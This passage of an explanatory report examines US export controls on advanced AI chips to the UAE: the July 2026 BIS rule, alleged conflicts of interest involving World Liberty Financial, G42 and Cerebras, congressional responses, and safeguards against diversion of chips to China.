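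Warren called the July rule "corrupt" on the day BIS released it, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Her objection concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons.

The Senate Banking Democrats' account draws mainly on press investigations. Four days before Trump's January 2025 inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Xiao and G42's general counsel later joined World Liberty's board.

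In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1, its stablecoin, to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer undertakes to redeem at a fixed value, here one dollar. The issuer receives dollars for the tokens, invests them and keeps the interest until the holder redeems them. At a 4% return, the $2 billion would earn

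$2 billion × 0.04 = $80 million a year

of which Bloomberg estimated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

The White House and World Liberty deny any conflict of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). CNBC noted that nothing in the July rule shows that the dealings influenced it. Reporters have documented the transactions in detail, but the claim that the transactions bought favorable policy is an inference from their timing and from who benefited.

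The timing only partly supports that inference. The Senate Banking Democrats list ten administration actions that helped the UAE, beginning with the CFIUS clearance of G42's investment in Cerebras in March 2025. But G42 had agreed by then to take only non-voting shares, which gave CFIUS an ordinary reason to approve the investment. The list also includes the decision to drop the diffusion rule, which benefited other countries too, such as Poland and Switzerland. G42 did not get approval to buy chips until November 2025, and only a first batch had arrived by July 2026, according to Just Security.

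The July rule's treatment of MGX is harder to explain. BIS named MGX, an investment company that had brought the president's family a lot of business, and promised it a favorable review. The reason may be innocent, since MGX is a major AI investor that has backed OpenAI and Anthropic.

In September 2025, Cerebras named 1789 Capital, an investment firm where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, among the investors in a $1.1 billion funding round. This created a potential conflict of interest because Cerebras needed export licenses from the Trump administration, but it does not show that anyone intervened. CFIUS had cleared G42's investment in Cerebras six months before the round, and Cerebras already had a license for the CS-2 in 2024, under Biden.

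A process with a conflict of interest can still produce a sound rule, but the conflict matters to the security case because the July rule leaves so much to officials' discretion. They will decide whether G42 has become a US company, whether its exemption continues and how to handle MGX's applications. Someone who doubts their motives has less reason to rely on those decisions as safeguards.

### What the critics want and what Congress plans

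Few of these critics propose a permanent ban on sales to the Gulf. FDD asked for an intelligence review of the reported missile transfer and said the administration should consider suspending further technology transfers to the UAE during the review, and possibly revoking existing licenses. The criticism in Just Security is mainly about the loss of oversight and how little Washington received in exchange. Warren wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS to explain the July rule under oath. She also wants exporters to tag chips so the government can tell which country they go to.

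Congress may soon require something like those tags. In early December 2026, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, approved adding three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require the department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, by location or through inventory checks. The act would presumably cover a CS-3 in Abu Dhabi.

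The AI Overwatch Act, the most prominent of the three, would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Those countries include China, Iran, Russia, North Korea and Cuba, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). So the ban is not aimed at the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The bill also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, which could affect G42's cloud business. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced-chip sales. Even if that power extended to the Gulf, it would not stop shipments to G42 that need no license.

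Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their announced plans so far center on investigations. In July 2026, Warren and other Senate Democrats called for hearings on whether Emirati investments in World Liberty had influenced decisions on chips and arms. That month she invoked a statutory power to demand records on the enforcement of chip controls against China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). She is now in line to chair that committee, which oversees export controls.

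Since the election, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal have begun investigating whether Nvidia's $26 million in contributions to Trump's projects influenced approval of its sales to China, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval* (2026). The current Senate's banking committee has also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on December 17 to answer questions about Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026).

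A Democratic majority can compel testimony about the UAE rule much more easily than it can repeal the rule, because repeal would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

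## The case for selling to the Gulf, and what Cerebras has argued

Cerebras has more to lose from Gulf restrictions than its larger rivals, and its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, has argued against them. In May 2025 he attacked the diffusion rule in The Register, a technology news site, arguing that it hurt American chipmakers and kept them out of new markets (Briefly, *Cerebras CEO blasts US trade policy, scores IBM customer win*). Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before its release. Some startups, however, wanted stricter controls.

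The rule's opponents largely won. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026).

### Feldman on allies and adversaries

In October 2025 BIS was no longer enforcing the diffusion rule, but Cerebras still needed licenses and did not know what the terms would be. Feldman said that "practical solutions" could reduce the risk of advanced chips reaching China, according to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion* (2025). He also called it "very much in the US interest" to deploy American computing infrastructure in the Gulf, Central Asia and Southeast Asia. Cerebras wanted 40 megawatts of computing power in Abu Dhabi and planned to expand its UAE staff from 18 to 50. That month Feldman told Reuters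 he was "very confident" that the UAE would have big clusters of Cerebras machines (Maccioni).

Two years earlier, Feldman had sounded much stricter. BIS had just tightened its controls on China, and Nvidia was designing weaker chips to stay within the new limits. Feldman told The Register that Nvidia had "armed China single-handedly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras Boss Calls Nvidia ‘Un-American’ for Sanctions-Swerving GPUs*. He said companies that look for loopholes in a national-security rule make themselves look "un-American" and should obey the rule's spirit as well as its letter.

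The two positions are compatible in principle. Arguing openly against a rule is different from designing a product to get around it, and Feldman said in the 2023 interview that he believed in doing business with US allies. He is therefore consistent only if the UAE counts as a US ally.

When Feldman gave that interview, the US government did not treat the UAE as an ally for chip exports. BIS had extended its controls to the country only weeks before. Washington named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status short of a treaty alliance, and moved it to the list of close partners in July 2026. US policy now matches Feldman's view of the UAE, but Cerebras was doing business with G42 well before that change.

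His October 2025 list of regions is harder to defend as a list of allies. In November 2026, BIS added license requirements for four Southeast Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Feldman's standard can also be applied to Condor Galaxy, the network of supercomputers that Cerebras built for G42 in the United States. After October 2023, G42 could use machines in California that Cerebras would have needed a license to ship to Abu Dhabi. This complied with the rule as written, but someone as strict as Feldman was about Nvidia might ask whether it complied with the rule's spirit. It is a much weaker example of evasion than a chip built to sit just below a limit, because the companies had announced the project before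 the rule existed and American authorities could still reach the machines.

Both positions suited Cerebras commercially. The company had never done business in China, so strict controls there cost it no sales and hurt a rival. G42 supplied at least 80% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 2024, a share Feldman admitted to Semafor was "a lot". He could still be right about the Gulf, but given this interest, his word alone is weak evidence that safeguards there would work.

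### Huawei as the alternative

Nvidia and the Trump administration have made a broader case for exports. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said in May 2025 that the president wanted the company to sell as many of its chips as possible worldwide, according to Fortune (2025). Much of this case depends on the claim that countries denied American chips will buy Chinese ones, especially from Huawei.

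Huang said in April 2025 that Huawei had made "enormous progress" and that China was "right behind us", according to NTD's *US Issues Huawei Chips Warning, Signaling New AI Diffusion Rule*. He later said that Chinese researchers who could not get enough Nvidia chips would use Chinese ones. These remarks are better evidence about China than about the Gulf, because Gulf companies can buy Huawei's chips only if Huawei has some left to export after supplying Chinese customers.

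Huawei probably had few advanced AI chips to export in 2025. Kessler told a House hearing that June that the company could make at most 200,000 that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Even if Huawei had sent the UAE every chip it made, it could not have replaced the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year in the preliminary US agreement. Its output may have grown since, so the comparison is less certain for 2026.

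In May 2025, BIS also issued guidance that in effect forbids anyone, American or not, to use, sell, finance or service Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. BIS based the guidance on General Prohibition 10, a part of the EAR that bars dealing in goods made or moved in violation of the export rules. A Gulf company that bought Ascends would risk its access to American chips.

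However, the threat works only on a buyer with something to lose. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment because it wanted American technology more, and it would have had little reason to do so if Washington had offered none. The Huawei argument is therefore fairly strong against a total ban but weak against caps, slower approvals or tougher conditions, which are closer to what most critics want.

This argument is also weaker for Cerebras alone than for American chipmakers as a group, because if BIS refused only Cerebras's licenses, Abu Dhabi would most likely buy more from Nvidia or AMD.

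### Investment and ties to American technology

Another argument is that sales bind the Gulf to American suppliers. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that selling to G42 and Humain keeps the region "anchored to the American technology stack" as it builds larger data centers. The institute, a Washington research group, describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" won by whoever has the most computing power, and concludes that the United States must expand its capacity through partners overseas. The Commerce Department similarly said its November 2025 approvals would promote American dominance in AI.

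Gulf data centers add to total computing power if American companies have chips but no electricity to run them, because a data center in Abu Dhabi can put those idle chips to work. If chips are scarce, as Senate Democrats argued in 2025, each one sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for use elsewhere. Even when Gulf data centers do add computing power, it strengthens the United States only if Americans or their partners control its use.

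Cerebras's history gives some support to the claim about ties. Semafor reported that G42 trained its Arabic language model, Jais, on Condor Galaxy and used the network for parts of a later model, K2 Think. A customer that has written its training software for one company's machines has to do extra work to switch to another's. But the machines G42 used were in the United States, so this tie is not evidence that the hardware has to go to the Gulf.

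Supporters also point to Emirati investment. The $1 trillion that BIS cited in July 2026 covers aviation, metals and energy as well as AI. The Federal Register notice does not break the figure down by year or project, so it does not show how much of the money has arrived or how much came in return for chips.

G42's promise is more specific. When it received its first chip approval in November 2025, it pledged to keep matching in the United States what it builds in the UAE, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*. Its record was good by one measure, since in the autumn of 2024 it had about four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, largely through Cerebras, Semafor reported. But G42 built that capacity before the 2025 agreements, so the agreements did not cause it. The ratio will fall as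 the Abu Dhabi campus grows unless G42 builds much more in the United States.

The American side has also been slow to deliver. US licensing at times delayed joint projects in the UAE, according to The Edge Singapore, and only a small part of the Abu Dhabi campus was due to start running in 2026.

Cerebras's part is small even if everything goes to plan. Its 40-megawatt target is less than 1% of the campus's capacity and about 5% of what OpenAI has ordered from the company.

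### Safeguards in place of refusal

Feldman's "practical solutions" are central to the case for selling the chips, because few supporters deny that China would like access to them. G42 addresses this concern with its Regulated Technology Environment, a secured part of its computing infrastructure for American chips that need US approval. G42 says it developed the system under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. Within it, G42 screens staff before authorizing them, controls who can enter the site or log in, records what they do, and separates the regulated machines from the rest. These controls draw on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security measures.

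G42 plans to add cryptographic tracking of the work the chips do and a "common operating picture", a continuous record of where each chip is, who controls it and what its authorized use is. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | Status |
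|---|---|---|
| Staff screening, access controls and logs | Unauthorized users | Operating by April 2026, according to the State Department |
| Common operating picture | Chips that leave their approved site | G42 and its US partners were still exploring it in April 2026 |
| Cryptographic tracking | Unapproved work on approved chips | G42 intends to add it |
| BIS export control officer in the UAE | Missing machines, false paperwork | In place |
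| License conditions | Breaches by the seller or the buyer | Unpublished, and absent where no license is needed |

Public statements differ on whether the common operating picture already exists. In November 2025, G42 said its chip licenses built on one that the two countries had already developed, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Five months later, the State Department said G42 and its partners were "exploring" one, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 may have used the phrase loosely in November, but a buyer deciding how far to trust the system would want to know which parts of it exist.

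G42 has not explained how it will check a chip's location. One known method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers

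which, for a server in Abu Dhabi, rules out China. The check works against smuggling but not against rental, because a chip gives the same reply from Abu Dhabi whether its user is an Emirati hospital or a Chinese company's subsidiary. The logs have to catch the subsidiary.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. The public descriptions come from G42 and from governments that want the partnership to succeed. In November 2025, Commerce said BIS was still "engaging" with G42 and Humain about the security requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*), so officials may not have settled the details when they announced the approvals. Even the Middle East Institute, which favors the sales, raised the idea of publicizing the requirements. Doing so would let independent experts judge whether the rules were strict enough, though it would not prove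 compliance.

G42 built its secure environment partly to meet license obligations, but under the July 2026 rule it no longer needs a license. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 has a strong reason to keep the controls running until April 2027, when its exemption is due to expire. After that, whether it keeps them depends largely on what BIS asks for in return for an extension.

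Both sides of the debate can cite events in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and later inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

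Supporters of Gulf sales can note that the suspected diversion took place elsewhere, and that BIS left the UAE off its list of five higher-risk countries. But Megaspeed already had the chips by the time the inspectors arrived. Johnson cites reports that the executive helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. A seller with that much revenue at stake is a poor substitute for an independent inspector, and Cerebras depends on its Emirati customers far more than Nvidia depended on Megaspeed. Inspections also cost money. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* points out that more licensed trade will require more resources to monitor license conditions.

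### Whether a wafer is harder to divert

Cerebras's hardware may be less likely to be diverted than ordinary chips, though this is inferred from how the machines work rather than from attempts to steal them.

The simplest advantage is that there are fewer machines to count. Condor Galaxy 3, the Dallas supercomputer, has 64 CS-3s, according to Cerebras' *AI Supercomputers*. Matching its advertised computing power would take about 8,000 H100s. An inspector could check 64 machines in a morning and would easily notice if one were missing.

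A thief would also have trouble using a CS-3. It needs liquid cooling and a suitable power supply, and it runs programs through Cerebras's own software. Nvidia's chips have a large secondhand market, and many engineers in China know how to run them. The CS-3 has neither advantage, and Cerebras could refuse to repair or update a stolen one. A government laboratory with time and money might still get it working.

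The CS-3's size is a weaker protection against smuggling than it seems. The system fits in less than half of a standard equipment rack but does the work of at least a dozen H100s, so anyone who managed to smuggle and run one would have moved a lot of computing power in a single crate.

None of this hinders someone who rents time on a CS-3 in Abu Dhabi. Identity checks and logs matter more against that risk than the unusual hardware does.

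### The burden on small sellers

Cerebras has warned investors that export rules may favor rivals with more influence in Washington. Even a rule that treats every seller alike might hurt a small company more than a large one.

Waiting for a license costs exporters far more than the paperwork. BIS estimated in the Federal Register notice that the July rule would mean about 50 fewer license applications a year, saving exporters a total of 25 hours and $950. That estimate excludes the cost of lawyers and security systems. When BIS held back approvals for G42 for six months in 2025, Nvidia could sell the same chips to other buyers. Cerebras had few other buyers of comparable size, and until it won the OpenAI contract that December, it had little other business to show investors.

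Nvidia can also withstand an unfavorable export decision better than Cerebras can. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, and the company expected to lose $5.5 billion in revenue, NTD reported. That is almost 11 times Cerebras's total revenue in 2025.

The H20 restriction is also evidence that influence alone does not determine export decisions. Nvidia lost that decision even though Huang had access to the president that Feldman could not match, and it had already lost the fight over the diffusion rule under Biden. Small sellers can also do business in the Gulf. Cerebras had obtained licenses for three generations of its systems by April 2026, and it too had an investor with a Trump family connection. Groq, another small American chipmaker, won a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia in February 2025.

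Cerebras's clearest disadvantage is the July rule's list of approved recipients. Most of the eight American companies on the list are already large Nvidia customers, while MBZUAI, Cerebras's largest customer, is missing. The rule therefore helps Nvidia more, whether or not BIS intended it to, even though it formally treats a CS-3 going to G42 the same as an Nvidia server.
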